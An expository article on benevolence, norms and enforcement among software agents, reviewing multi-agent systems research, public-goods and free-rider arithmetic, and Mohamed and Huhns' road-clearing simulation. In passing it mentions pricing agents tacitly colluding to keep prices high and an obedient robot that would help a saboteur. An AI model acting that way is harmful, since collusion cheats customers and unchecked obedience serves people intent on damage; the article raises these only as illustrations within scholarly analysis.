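# Benevolence and social norms among software agents, and how the norms are enforced

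## Software agents, norms and the problem of social order

A software agent is a program that pursues goals and chooses its own actions in an environment it shares with others. When agents with different owners meet on a network or in a market, they can help or hinder each other and keep or break agreements, and no single program directs them all. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how such a population might reach social order, a stable pattern of conduct in a group. They have borrowed heavily from sociology, philosophy and law, notably the ideas of benevolence and norms. Benevolence is helping others, or the group, unasked and without expecting an immediate return. A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group's members maintain through their reactions to conformity and violation. Social order can be bad, as when pricing agents tacitly agree to keep their owners' prices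 high.

### Agents and the systems they share

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, list four properties of an agent in the weak and fairly uncontentious sense of the word. It works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people. It responds in good time to changes in its surroundings. It also takes the initiative towards a goal. Their example, which they imagined as a future scenario, is a personal assistant program that detects an email accepting its owner's conference paper. Without prompting, the program starts on the travel arrangements by consulting databases and other networked sources, and soon presents the owner with the cheapest and most convenient options.

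Many researchers in artificial intelligence use "agent" in a stronger sense, for a program that they describe or build in mental terms such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings defend this usage as practical, because a mental description may be the only manageable one for a very complex program. One can also coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but this adds nothing, because we understand the switch well enough without it.

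A current example is the language-model agent, which uses a large language model to make its decisions. All the participants on Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site, are AI agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents there, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. As Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, a traditional agent runs on beliefs, goals and plans written by a programmer, while a language-model agent draws on what the model absorbed in training, steered by prompts, memory and tools. An older knowledge-based system could store a new fact that a programmer gave it. A fact in a prompt affects only the current session, and changing the model itself requires expensive retraining. The same presumably goes for rules of conduct. An owner can put a rule into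 the prompt, but cannot inspect the model to see whether the rule will outweigh what the model learned in training.

In an open system, agents from different makers can enter and leave, so no designer controls them all. The designer of an electronic marketplace, for example, can fix the message formats and the order of bidding, but cannot rewrite the goals of a stranger's buying agent or count on the stranger having understood the rules in the same way. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, report Davidsson and Johansson's conclusion that the more open an artificial society is, the more it has to rely on the agents' own designers and owners for norm-governed behaviour. In a closed society, whoever runs the environment can ensure such behaviour. People also cannot easily intervene case by case. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025),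 in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of AI agents to arise unplanned, closely tied to the human economy, with transactions at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight.

### The benevolent agent assumption

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of several programs working on problems together, avoided most of this difficulty by assumption. Nearly all of them assumed that the agents in a system had identical goals, or at least goals that did not conflict, and studied how agents could best divide a task and share resources without interfering with each other. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) named this assumption about goals the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. "Benevolent" agents in this sense trade information and carry out tasks on request because their goals do not conflict, which is different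 from helping unasked.

They complained that the assumption of benevolence removed most of what there was to study. Automated vehicles from two allied armies may meet with different goals, though each side expects some cooperation from the other. Even enemies may both gain by avoiding combat for a while. An automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary has to represent its owner's wishes. Robots that build a space station together share one overall goal but will still clash over details when fuel runs low or parts drift away. All these cases involve partial conflict, which agents that can only assume goodwill have no way to handle.

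Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed binding promises instead. In one of their examples, two agents each have two possible moves. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| First agent plays B | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

The first agent gets more from A whatever the second does. The second can work this out and replies with B, so each gets 2. Both would do better at the bottom left, with 3 and 5, but without a binding agreement the first agent would switch to A and take 4. In the 1985 scheme, each agent submits the set of joint moves it would accept, and the deal is a joint move that appears in both sets. If there are several, a fair arbiter chooses one. Suppose the first agent offers every outcome worth at least 3 to it, and the second offers only the outcome worth 5 to it. The bottom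 left is then the only joint move in both sets, and both agents must carry it out.

Rosenschein and Genesereth stipulate that agents must keep their part of a deal. This is harmless in a laboratory, where one team writes all the programs. In an open system, somebody has to enforce the deal, and enforcement takes effort that each agent has an incentive to leave to others.

### Free riders, and who pays to punish them

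Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm* (2001), give examples of useful work that no particular agent has to do. An agent in an information system might remove locks that failed processes have left on shared data, or close network connections that a program left open when it ended early. Everyone who uses the system benefits, but only the agent that does the work spends time on it.

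Economists study such situations with the public goods game. Suppose four agents share a database, and each has 10 units of processing time that it can keep for its own work or spend on upkeep. Each unit of upkeep produces 1.6 units of benefit, which the four share equally, whether or not they contributed. If all four contribute everything, the total benefit is 64 and each agent gets 16. If only three do so, the total benefit is 48, or 12 for each agent. The contributors end with 12, while the fourth agent ends with 22 because it also kept its original 10. The fourth agent is a free rider, meaning that it shares the benefit without contributing. Its choice is in its own interest, since a unit spent on upkeep returns only 0.4 units to the spender, whatever the others do. But if all four agents reason this way, each ends with 10 units instead of 16.

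The obvious remedy is punishment. Any contributor could give up 1 unit to make the free rider lose 3, for instance by refusing it some service. If all three contributors did this, the free rider would end up with 13 units instead of 22, which is less than the 16 it would have had by contributing.

But punishment creates a free-rider problem of its own, because each of the three punishers gives up one unit and ends with 11. If one of them leaves the job to the other two, it keeps its 12, and the free rider loses only 6 and ends with 16. That is what the free rider would have earned by contributing, so the punishment no longer deters it. Repeating the game changes the payoffs but does not remove the problem. If the free rider reforms, every contributor gets 16 in the next round instead of 12, so a punisher may recover its unit, but a contributor that did not punish gains just as much without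 giving anything up. Such an agent is a second-order free rider, which contributes to the common good but not to enforcement.

A group might respond with a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. Somebody then has to enforce the metanorm, and the same problem recurs at each higher level. Credible threats make this problem less serious, because agents don't have to carry them out unless another agent tests them. In the example, if the free rider is sure that all three others will punish it, it contributes, and nobody spends a unit on punishment. It is unclear whether agents from different makers can be that sure of each other.

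### Regularities, conventions, norms and laws

So far "norm" has meant any standard that a group upholds, which is different from related ideas such as a statistical regularity. De Marzo and colleagues found several of the statistical patterns of human online communities on Moltbook. For example, a small share of the agents accounts for a large share of the activity, and interest in a post decays with time. These regularities do not imply that an agent ought to post much or little, or that other agents would object if it did otherwise. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) similarly note in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that all people eat, sleep and breathe, but that none of these is a convention.

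A convention is a regularity that each agent follows because the others do. The usual example is driving on the left in Britain, which began as an informal practice and later became law. Conventions are largely self-enforcing, because a driver who departs from this one is the first to suffer. Common message formats for software agents work in much the same way. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, a November 2026 article in the trade news outlet PYMNTS, reported that rival AI companies were developing shared protocols so that their agents could communicate. Each company has a reason to use the protocol that the rest use. But a shared protocol does not stop an agent from making a correctly formatted promise and then breaking it.

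Social norms matter where an agent could gain by deviating, as the free rider does. Andrighetto and colleagues cite Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela's general form for such norms, in which an individual of kind F in group G ought to perform task T in situation C. For the shared database, the norm might be that any user with write access ought to remove a dead lock when it finds one. Boella and colleagues quote the sociologist Jack Gibbs, who wrote that the various types of norms involve a shared judgement of what behaviour ought to be, a shared expectation of what it will be, and particular reactions to it. Those reactions include sanctions, which range from fines and exclusion to blame and praise. The sanction for breaking an informal social norm is often just a change in how others treat the offender, such as a loss of standing among friends who got no help. That works only on someone who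 cares about standing. Most people do, but the standard designs for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions contain no social attitudes, so a designer who wants agents to care about such losses has to build that in.

A legal norm comes from an authority, which writes it down, publishes it and enforces it through courts. Software systems have something close to this when a platform's operator sets rules for the agents on it. An obligation is narrower than these general standards because it applies a norm to a particular agent, requiring that agent to do or avoid something. The norm about dead locks covers every agent with write access, now and in the future. When one of those agents finds a dead lock, it has an obligation, which it can fulfil or violate.

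All these norms regulate conduct that could take place without them. Other rules create the thing they are about. A certain printed note counts as money, and a certain message counts as a bid in an online auction, only because a rule makes it so. Philosophers call such rules constitutive, and they call rules that require, forbid or permit conduct regulative. Andrighetto and colleagues include a case in which an act breaks a regulative rule but is valid under constitutive ones. A priest's church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to raise their children in the faith. He marries them without the promise. He has broken a regulative rule and may face a penalty, but the marriage is valid under the church's constitutive rules. Similarly, an auction agent can place a valid bid that its owner had forbidden. An agent that sends the wrong kind of message has failed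 to bid, but it hasn't violated anything.

### Normative multi-agent systems

A normative multi-agent system combines agents with explicit norms that the agents can decide whether to follow. In their 2006 definition, Boella and colleagues also require the norms to specify how, and how far, the agents can change them. They reject an older definition by Jones and Carmo partly because it gave the agents no such control.

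Designers often used to rule out illegal behaviour in the specification, a technique known as regimentation, and they can still do so in places. But a specification that leaves no room for violations cannot cover what should happen after one, and in an open system some agent will sooner or later do something the designers did not foresee. Boella and colleagues therefore treat norms as soft constraints, which agents are free to disobey. For example, a passenger can board a train without a ticket but may then meet an inspector. This approach requires someone to check for violations.

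There is less agreement on what "explicit" requires. The strict reading, which Andrighetto and colleagues discuss, requires norms to be represented as norms both in the system and inside the agents, while the looser one requires only that the overall specification contain them. Language-model agents fit neither reading neatly. A norm in a prompt is written explicitly in plain English, but the model acts on it through numerical weights in which no one can point to the norm.

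The field took shape around 2000. By then, electronic marketplaces and other open systems had made limited trust between independently built agents a practical concern, and some researchers were already using simulated societies to study human ones. *Social Order in Multiagent Systems* (Conte and Dellarocas, 2001), which grew out of a meeting in Barcelona in 2000, brought these interests together. Its contributors shared the premise that norms and other social institutions are vital to multi-agent systems, and the book aimed to survey the approaches, from formal analyses of normative concepts to agent architectures and working systems. Its chapters discuss why agents comply with norms and why they should, whether incentives are enough to produce order, benevolence as a norm, and agents that deliberate about norms; one covers home health care. A symposium on normative multi-agent systems followed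 in 2005, then seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012. About forty specialists were invited to the 2012 seminar. The resulting book offers three definitions of a normative multi-agent system, and its opening chapter describes complete agreement on what a norm is as impossible.

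## What it means for a software agent to be benevolent

By 2001, researchers were using the term "benevolent agent" in at least three ways. Some meant agents whose goals do not conflict, some meant agents that do whatever other agents ask, and a few meant agents that help without being asked. Critics objected that a benevolent agent cannot be autonomous or rational. The strength of these objections depends on the definition.

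### Common goals, obedience and unrequested help

Rosenschein and Genesereth define benevolence as the absence of conflicting goals, which makes it a property of a population. Whether a single agent is benevolent in this sense depends on what the others want, so a newcomer with conflicting goals can end the benevolence of agents that have not changed. Mohamed and Huhns report that Durfee, Lesser and Corkill objected to the label in 1987 because they considered an agent selfish if it acted only on its own interpretation of the common goals, however well its work suited the others.

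In their 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings describe benevolence as the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and that every agent will "therefore" always try to do what others ask. That conclusion follows only if agents are also disposed to help. A commuter whose goals don't conflict with a stranger's wish for a freshly painted fence still won't stop to paint it. Many later authors defined benevolence as this disposition alone. Mohamed and Huhns report that Jennings and Campos, in *Towards a social level characterisation of socially responsible agents* (1997), apply the word to agents that accept all requests and perform every goal they can, first come, first served. Luck and d'Inverno, in *Engagement and Cooperation in Motivated Agent Modelling* (1996), give the example of a robot that picks up panels and rivets them onto a hull whenever it is asked, without evaluating the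 request.

An agent that does whatever it is asked can do harm. For example, an obedient shipyard robot will rivet a panel onto the wrong hull if someone asks, and it will help a saboteur as readily as it helps a shipbuilder.

In their 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*, Conte and Castelfranchi describe a benevolent agent as one that adopts the goals and interests of others without being asked, even when the recipients don't expect it. This includes help that the recipient could not have known to ask for. For example, an agent that will need a database record in an hour may not know that a crashed program has left the record locked, and a benevolent agent could remove the lock. But the helper must work out for itself what others need, and it can be wrong. If the program that holds the lock is only slow, removing the lock may corrupt the data.

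### Three reasons to adopt another agent's goal

Conte and Castelfranchi build their account on goal adoption, which means taking on another agent's goal as one's own. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a set of reading notes on their book, states that one agent adopts another's goal if it wants the other to achieve that goal for as long as it believes the other wants to. For example, an agent that has adopted a colleague's goal and is reserving computer time for the colleague's job will drop the reservation if it learns that the colleague no longer needs the time.

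In 1992, Castelfranchi distinguished three types of adoption by the reason behind each. Suppose one agent has compiled a reliable list of flight prices and a second agent needs such a list.

- In terminal adoption, the first agent sends the list because the second needs it, with no advantage to itself in view. Castelfranchi also called this type benevolent.
- In instrumental adoption, it sends the list because it gains something by doing so, such as a fee. Mohamed and Huhns's example is feeding chickens, which serves the chickens' goal of growing and our goal of having more to eat.
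- In cooperative adoption, it sends the list because the two agents share a goal. They may both be arranging travel for the same conference.

An observer sees the same message whether an agent shares its list to help another agent or to earn a fee. *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1999) illustrates a similar difficulty with people in a park. When it suddenly rains, they all run to the only tree, each to keep dry. A troupe of dancers might make the same movements because their choreography brings them together at that tree, but only the dancers are cooperating. The operator of an open system usually cannot inspect an agent's goals, so a record of helpful acts is weak evidence of why the agent helped. The reason becomes apparent when circumstances change, because an agent that shared its list for a fee stops sharing it when it is no longer paid.

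### Four conditions and some hard cases

Mohamed and Huhns (1998), in *Benevolent Agents*, started from a dictionary, which defined benevolence as a kind action done from good will, as a moral duty that the law cannot enforce. In their 2001 chapter they replaced this with four conditions:

1. The agent helps others voluntarily, without a command to do so.
2. It intends its action to benefit the society to which it belongs.
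3. It does not expect an immediate reward or benefit.
4. It acts while pursuing a goal of its own, and the action neither prevents it from reaching that goal nor helps it to do so.

An agent that removes a dead program's lock from a record it does not need meets all four conditions. If the agent is itself waiting for the record, the same act advances its own goal and no longer counts as benevolent, although other users gain just as much. This distinction makes more sense if the definition is meant to pick out help that self-interest would not have produced, but it is odd if only effects matter. Mohamed and Huhns ran into this problem in 1998, when they simulated agents carrying boxes across a grid. In one layout, boxes blocked the way to the drop zone. Agents that moved obstacles delivered all 31 boxes in 308 moves, while those that would not move them delivered none. Mohamed and Huhns conceded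 that this contradicted their definition, because the agents had to help in order to finish and were rewarded immediately.

Sharing search results with a rival is harder to classify. Mohamed and Huhns say that a business agent trying to get the best deal on a contract will not help its competitors. Suppose two shopping agents want the last cheap seat on a flight. If the agent that finds it first tells the other, it may lose the seat and fail at its own goal, so the fourth condition rules out telling. Once its owner has the ticket, the agent can share what it knows about other flights with almost no harm to that goal. But if the owner also wants to stay ahead of the rival over many purchases, each shared result slightly reduces that advantage. Whether the agent should share therefore depends on how one writes down its goals, which the four conditions do not cover.

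Mohamed and Huhns are inconsistent about whether help given on request can be benevolent. Their first condition excludes only commands, and their example of a benevolent query agent shares its results with other agents "when asked". Yet in defending benevolence against its critics, they insist that benevolent acts do not follow requests. Requested help does seem benevolent if the helper could have refused, because a person who gives a tourist directions is no less kind if the tourist asked for them. Unrequested help is the more interesting case for open systems, because an agent cannot ask for help with a problem it has not noticed.

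An agent may also clear locks where others will notice, so that they will choose it as a trading partner next month. The third condition, read literally, allows this because the reward is not immediate. In Castelfranchi's classification, it is plainly instrumental adoption. Mohamed and Huhns cite Conte and Castelfranchi in support of the condition, but the word "immediate" allows much of what terminal adoption excludes. They need the word because they also believe that benevolent agents profit in the long run. In *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, Glass and Grosz (2003) call agents of this kind "socially conscious". These agents accept choices that are worse for them individually because they benefit over time from a better-off society, and Glass and Grosz distinguish this from benevolence.

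### Whether a benevolent agent can be autonomous

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and what it is autonomous from, such as its environment or other agents. He separates executive autonomy, which roughly concerns how an agent pursues a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns where its goals come from. The debate over benevolence is about goals, and Castelfranchi rejected "universally and genetically benevolent" agents as neither autonomous nor rational.

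Luck and d'Inverno supply the premises for the charge about autonomy. In their framework, an agent is anything that serves a goal, so that even a table is an agent while it holds up a computer. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which produce its goals. Greed, for instance, does not describe any state of the world to bring about, but it may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. The riveting robot becomes autonomous if it has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation, since it will then decide for itself when to rivet, recharge its batteries or pause to cool down. The argument runs as follows:

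1. An autonomous agent adopts another agent's goal only if this is to its own advantage, as its motivations determine it.
2. A benevolent agent adopts whatever goal another agent requests, without evaluating it.
3. A benevolent agent therefore adopts goals whether or not they are to its advantage.
4. So a benevolent agent is not autonomous.

d'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge (1997), in *Cooperation Structures*, accordingly assume agents that are autonomous "in that they are not benevolent". For each pair of agents, they list the goals that the first is willing to adopt on behalf of the second. An agent can also refuse, so cooperation can fail even when everyone involved has the necessary skills. But nothing in this formalism rules out the obedient agent. It is simply an agent whose list, for every other agent, contains everything it is able to do.

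Critics had argued that an agent which accepts every request is not autonomous. Mohamed and Huhns do not dispute this, but they define a benevolent agent differently, as one that helps voluntarily. A driver who stops to drag a mattress off the road, for example, chooses to do so, and no other driver told him to or will punish him for driving on. This definition fits poorly with their title, *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, because a group usually upholds a norm by reacting to those who break it. By "norm" they seem to mean only that many members of the society are willing to help.

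The first premise also counts against unrequested help, so changing the definition does not answer the objection. If an autonomous agent adopts another's goals only to its own advantage, it cannot adopt them as ends in themselves, whether or not anyone asked for help. The force of this argument depends on what counts as an advantage. Luck and d'Inverno quote a psychologist's definition of motivation that includes any wish, desire or preference about an outcome, and their formal definition requires only that an autonomous agent have some motivations. A concern for other agents would qualify, and an agent that satisfies this concern by helping remains autonomous by their own standard. If "advantage" has to mean selfish gain, then autonomous agents are selfish by definition, and we learn nothing new about benevolence from the objection.

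Castelfranchi's word "genetically" raises a further worry, that an agent built to help may not be choosing to help. Mohamed and Huhns attribute benevolent acts to "goodness, love, and friendship", but in their 1998 program benevolence is a rule to move aside any box that blocks the path to the target. No other agent commands this at the time, yet the agent has no more choice than the riveting robot. The same question arises for language-model agents, whose helpfulness comes from training. Bryson's *Limits of Autonomy* (2026) calls language-model companions "by no means autonomous" and depicts them as a model derived from human culture with designed and trained guardrails around it. But if an agent is autonomous only when its dispositions originate in itself, Luck and d'Inverno's robot is not autonomous either, since its designer gave it its hunger. It seems better to ask whether the agent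 can weigh a particular act of help against its other goals and decline. Mohamed and Huhns's later agents can do this, at least in a simple way, because they stop clearing the road when they are running late.

### Whether benevolence is rational

The charge of irrationality goes back to Castelfranchi, Miceli and Conte, who asked in 1991 why agents should adopt each other's goals at all. As Mohamed and Huhns present the argument, it has three premises:

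1. A rational agent acts to achieve its own goals.
2. Helping uses time and resources that the agent could have spent on those goals.
3. A benevolent agent gets nothing in return.

It follows that a benevolent agent wastes its resources and is irrational.

Mohamed and Huhns answer partly with their fourth condition. A driver taking a passenger with a heart attack to hospital will leave the mattress where it is, while a driver who is just exploring the town can stop without missing anything. This shows that benevolence need not defeat the agent's goals, but not that the agent has a reason to help. It also assumes that an agent either reaches a goal or doesn't. An agent that only has to arrive by noon loses nothing by giving up ten spare minutes, but if its owner prefers every minute saved, stopping always leaves the owner worse off.

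To give a positive reason for benevolence, they appeal to the long run and deny the third premise. They write that when a society does well, all its members must be doing well too, including the benevolent one. But a group can gain from an act while the agent that performs it loses. Suppose that clearing a lock takes an agent 3 seconds and saves each of 20 other agents 1 second. The group gains 17 seconds, but the helper loses 3. If all 21 agents clear one lock a day, each spends 3 seconds and saves 20. A free rider also saves 20 but spends nothing, so the long-run return, though real, gives no single agent a reason to help.

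Mohamed and Huhns also suggest that a benevolent act encourages others to act benevolently. This return does depend on whether the agent helps. In the example, the agent loses nothing overall if its help leads other agents to clear at least three locks that they would otherwise have left. Whether helping has this effect is an empirical question, and free riders would also benefit from any extra help. The return would go to helpers under reciprocity, where agents help only those who have helped them or may do so in future. But an agent that helps to get this return has adopted the other's goal instrumentally.

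A simpler answer is that benevolence can be rational even if the agent gets nothing in return. The first premise requires only that a rational agent pursue its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants others to do well does not waste resources by helping them. However, this does not give an agent that lacks such a goal any reason to adopt one, and in an open system each agent's designer or owner chooses its goals.

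### Weighing one's own utility against that of others

If an agent does care about others, its designer still has to decide how much it should give up for them. Jennings and Campos proposed a principle of social rationality, under which a member of a responsible society may perform an action if the joint benefit exceeds the joint loss. The joint figures combine what the agent gains or loses with what the society does. Hogg and Jennings (1997), in *Socially Rational Agents*, developed this into a decision rule based on utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone. In the version that Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, tested, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

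W(*a*) = *w*₁ × U_own(*a*) + *w*₂ × U_others(*a*).

U_own is the agent's own utility, U_others is the total utility of the other agents, and the two weights express how much the agent cares about each. The rule adapts a social welfare formula by the economist John Harsanyi.

Suppose an agent has an hour for its own search task. It can search without interruption, clear dead locks as it finds them, or abandon the search and spend the hour on upkeep. The table gives invented utilities for each option and the value of W under the five pairs of weights that Hogg and Jennings used. Each pair lists the agent's own weight first.

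| Action | Own utility | Others' utility | Selfish (1 : 0) | Selfish tendency (0.75 : 0.25) | Balanced (0.5 : 0.5) | Social tendency (0.25 : 0.75) | Selfless (0 : 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Clear locks on the way | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7.25 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 5 |
| Spend the hour on upkeep | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The selfish agent carries on with its search, as does the agent with a selfish tendency, though only narrowly. The balanced agent clears locks on the way, which gives the highest total for everyone. The other two abandon their own task. The principle of social rationality also permits abandoning the task, since the agent loses 10 compared with carrying on and the others gain 12. Mohamed and Huhns's fourth condition would forbid it. Even the balanced agent has no guaranteed minimum for itself, and it would also give up its search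 if the hour of upkeep were worth 14 to the others.

Hogg and Jennings tested these weights in a simulated park where six "firebosses" fought fires with one to three bulldozers each and could ask to borrow each other's. The less land burned, the higher their utility. The selfless agents never asked for help and granted every request they could, much like the obedient agents that earlier authors called benevolent. When all six agents used the same weights, the balanced ones lost the least land overall. The selfless ones did worse because they never borrowed idle bulldozers from other regions, but they still did better than the selfish ones, which wasted time on requests that nobody granted. A few selfish agents improved the results of a selfless population by putting idle bulldozers to use. As the share of selfish agents rose further, the selfless agents' results fell faster than those of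 balanced agents facing the same share. This was one simulated task, with each result averaged over 12 runs, but it suggests that unconditional helpfulness is a poor design even for the group.

The rule requires each agent to know what its actions are worth to every other agent, on a common scale. The firebosses estimated this from their past dealings with each other. Hogg and Jennings considered the calculation feasible for tens of agents, but thought it would in most cases take too much computation for hundreds or thousands. They got better results when an agent could change its weights and ignore some of the others, depending on the bulldozers it had and the danger of the fire. In some conditions, this reduced the land lost by almost 50 percent. The firebosses were all trying to save the same park, but in an open market an agent could exaggerate how much it needed help, and the rule doesn't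 prevent this.

David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, object to using utility at all. They argue that agents act to achieve goals, and that a company may knowingly lose money on a newspaper because it wants prestige. They also think an agent in a large society can more easily see which goals its action would serve than calculate everyone's utility. They therefore propose principles about goals. For example, an agent that knows its action will lead to another's goal may adopt that goal, and an agent that knows another wants it to perform an action may perform it. These principles are easier to apply than a weighted sum, but they do not specify how much of its own work an agent should give up when goals compete. David and colleagues leave such cases for later and assume for now that the agents have no conflicts, which is close to the assumption Rosenschein and Genesereth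 dropped in 1985.

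## When unrequested help benefits the whole group

Mohamed and Huhns argued that a benevolent agent benefits in the long run because its society does well. They simulated a road that fallen mattresses keep blocking to find out when unrequested help benefits a society.

Platt's *Social Traps* (1973) retells an example that the economist Thomas Schelling used in 1971. Thousands of cars are returning from a weekend on Cape Cod when a mattress falls from a station wagon onto a two-lane road. Each driver waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and steers around the mattress, and the queue grows for miles. Drivers far back do not know what is causing the delay. Those who reach the mattress have waited so long that they only want to get past it, and those who have passed it have nothing more to gain by moving it. Platt called this a missing-hero trap, because the group would gain if one person acted,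 but acting would leave that person worse off.

### The simulated road

Mohamed and Huhns built a simulator, Mattress in the Road, in which the road is 32 units long and time passes in clock cycles. In each cycle, a new car enters with a probability of 25% unless another car is blocking the entrance. There is also a 10% chance that the program picks a random spot on the road and drops a mattress there, provided the spot is behind a car and has no mattress yet. A car that reaches a mattress can avoid it, which takes 5 cycles, or remove it, which takes 10. Benevolent cars, or helpers, remove mattresses as long as they have time, while non-benevolent cars always avoid them.

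Each car gets a random time limit of 32 to 96 cycles, one to three times the length of the road. Once a helper has only as much time left as it needs to reach the end, it avoids mattresses like the other cars. Mohamed and Huhns take this as proof that helpers are rational. But under the rule as they describe it, a helper checks only whether it has any spare time, not whether it has the 10 cycles that a removal takes. A helper with 2 spare cycles would stop for a mattress and finish at least 8 cycles late. The simulator recorded the share of cars that arrived late, but Mohamed and Huhns report only average travel times.

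Each run lasted 2,000 cycles, enough for about 500 cars to enter at the default rate. Mohamed and Huhns changed one setting at a time and left the others at their defaults.

- **Traffic.** They compared a road with only helpers to a road with none, and varied the probability that a car enters. The helpers had the shorter average travel time at every traffic density. Above 80% the difference was small, because in heavy traffic cars wait for each other even when the road is clear.
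- **Mattresses.** They made the same comparison while varying the probability of a mattress. The helpers were faster up to about 40%, and beyond that the two roads did about equally well.
- **Share of helpers.** They then mixed the two types. Average travel time improved sharply once helpers made up more than 20% of the cars, and hardly changed beyond 50%. Mohamed and Huhns concluded that only about half of the agents need to be benevolent.

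### The break-even point

Suppose a car reaches a mattress and *n* other cars will pass the same spot later. If every car avoids the mattress, they lose 5(*n* + 1) cycles in total. If the first car removes it, that car loses 10 cycles and the others lose none. Removing the mattress therefore saves the group 5(*n* + 1) − 10 = 5(*n* − 1) cycles.

| Cars that follow | Total delay if all avoid the mattress | Total delay if the first car removes it | Group's saving | First car's extra delay |
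|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 105 | 10 | 95 | 5 |

The group breaks even with one follower and gains with two or more, while the car that removes the mattress is always 5 cycles worse off. These figures ignore queues, which can make the group's result better or worse. Two or three cars enter the road during the 10 cycles of a removal, and some of them may have to wait behind the helper. But cars also delay each other when they steer around a mattress one after another, and removing it prevents those delays.

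Mohamed and Huhns use the break-even case to explain why helpers lose their advantage when mattresses are common. They say a new mattress may fall so soon that a removal benefits only one other car. This explanation doesn't fit their simulator's rules very well. At a mattress probability of 40%, the program picks any given spot on a 32-unit road about once in 80 cycles, and about 20 cars enter in that time. Congestion would lower that number, but is very unlikely to bring it down to one.

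Their other explanation, that helpers run out of spare time, is more convincing, and a rough calculation supports it. If all time limits are equally likely and a car covers one unit per cycle, the average car has 32 spare cycles, enough for about three removals. At the default settings, at most 0.4 mattresses fall for every car that enters, so a road full of helpers can easily keep up. At a mattress probability of 40% there are up to 1.6 mattresses per car, and at 100% there are up to 4, which is more than the average helper has time to remove. Waiting in queues also uses up spare time, so helpers fall behind well before the probability reaches 100%.

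The same calculation roughly accounts for the results with mixed traffic. If 10% of the cars are helpers, up to 4 mattresses fall for each helper. With 20% helpers the number is 2, and with 50% it is 0.8, so additional helpers have little left to remove. In both experiments, helping starts or stops making a difference at around two mattresses per helper. If this is right, the 20% and 50% thresholds depend on the number of mattresses, and twice as many mattresses would require about twice the share of helpers.

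Mohamed and Huhns could not test this, because they never varied two settings together. They planned a regression of travel time on traffic, mattress probability and the share of helpers, but left it to later papers. They also kept the delays of 10 and 5 cycles fixed in all the runs they report, although the break-even point depends on them. If a removal took 60 cycles, the group would need 11 followers to break even.

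Help may also be useless because the obstacles are not in anyone's way. In their earlier box-carrying simulation, Mohamed and Huhns also tried layouts in which boxes did not seal off the drop zone. In one, where boxes merely obstructed the route, agents that moved them needed 435 moves on average, compared with 577 for agents that did not. In another, with 3 agents and 21 boxes, agents that moved obstacles needed slightly more moves than those that did not, 245 compared with 219. Each average comes from only three runs, so the small difference may be chance.

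### Why a driver would stop

Mohamed and Huhns fixed the share of helpers, and no car can learn or change its type. The cars that never help do better. When half the cars are helpers, each helper spends up to 8 cycles per trip on removals (0.8 mattresses at 10 cycles each), while the other cars drive on the same cleared road and spend almost none. The published averages combine all cars, so they do not show this difference. If cars could copy whichever type finished sooner, they would presumably stop helping, and the road would fill with mattresses again. The simulation shows when help is useful to a group, but not that self-interested agents would provide it.

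A driver who could remove a mattress from the road has even less reason to act than a player in the volunteer's dilemma. In that game, everyone benefits if at least one player gives something up. In one version that *Coopshift* (2026) uses, each of three players receives 4 if anyone volunteers, and each volunteer gives up 1.5. A player who expects nobody else to volunteer therefore gets 2.5 by volunteering and 0 otherwise. A car that removes a mattress loses 5 cycles whatever the others do, and it gains nothing from the cleared road because it will not pass that spot again.

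Software agents, however, often return to the same place. Suppose that working around a dead lock in a database takes 5 cycles and removing it takes 10. An agent that expects to meet the lock three times saves 5 cycles by removing it at once. Self-interest is then enough reason to remove the lock, although each agent would still prefer that another did it. Benevolence is needed mainly from agents that don't expect to return.

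### A shared store of results

The break-even calculation also applies to cleaning up after failed programs, the first use that Mohamed and Huhns proposed for benevolent agents. Clean-up is worthwhile for the group when enough other agents would run into the same obstacle. An agent that lacks the authority or ability to make the repair could notify one that has both. If notifying takes less effort than repairing, fewer other agents need to be affected for the help to be worthwhile.

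Their more ambitious proposal was a collective store, a large database to which agents contribute the results of their web searches. An agent with a similar query could take its answer from the store instead of visiting the same sites, which would also reduce traffic for everyone else. The store could combine contributions into new results. Agents with good connections could also use it to pass data to agents on slow handheld devices.

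The idea comes from simulations of groups that share food. Cecconi and Parisi (1998), in *Individual Versus Social Survival Strategies*, compared groups whose members kept what they found with groups whose members gave part of it to a central store, which redistributed it to the whole group. Both kinds survived in a favourable environment, though sharing weakened the selection for individuals good at finding food. In harsher conditions, on average over 25 runs, all the groups without a store died out within 6,000 cycles, while all those with a store survived.

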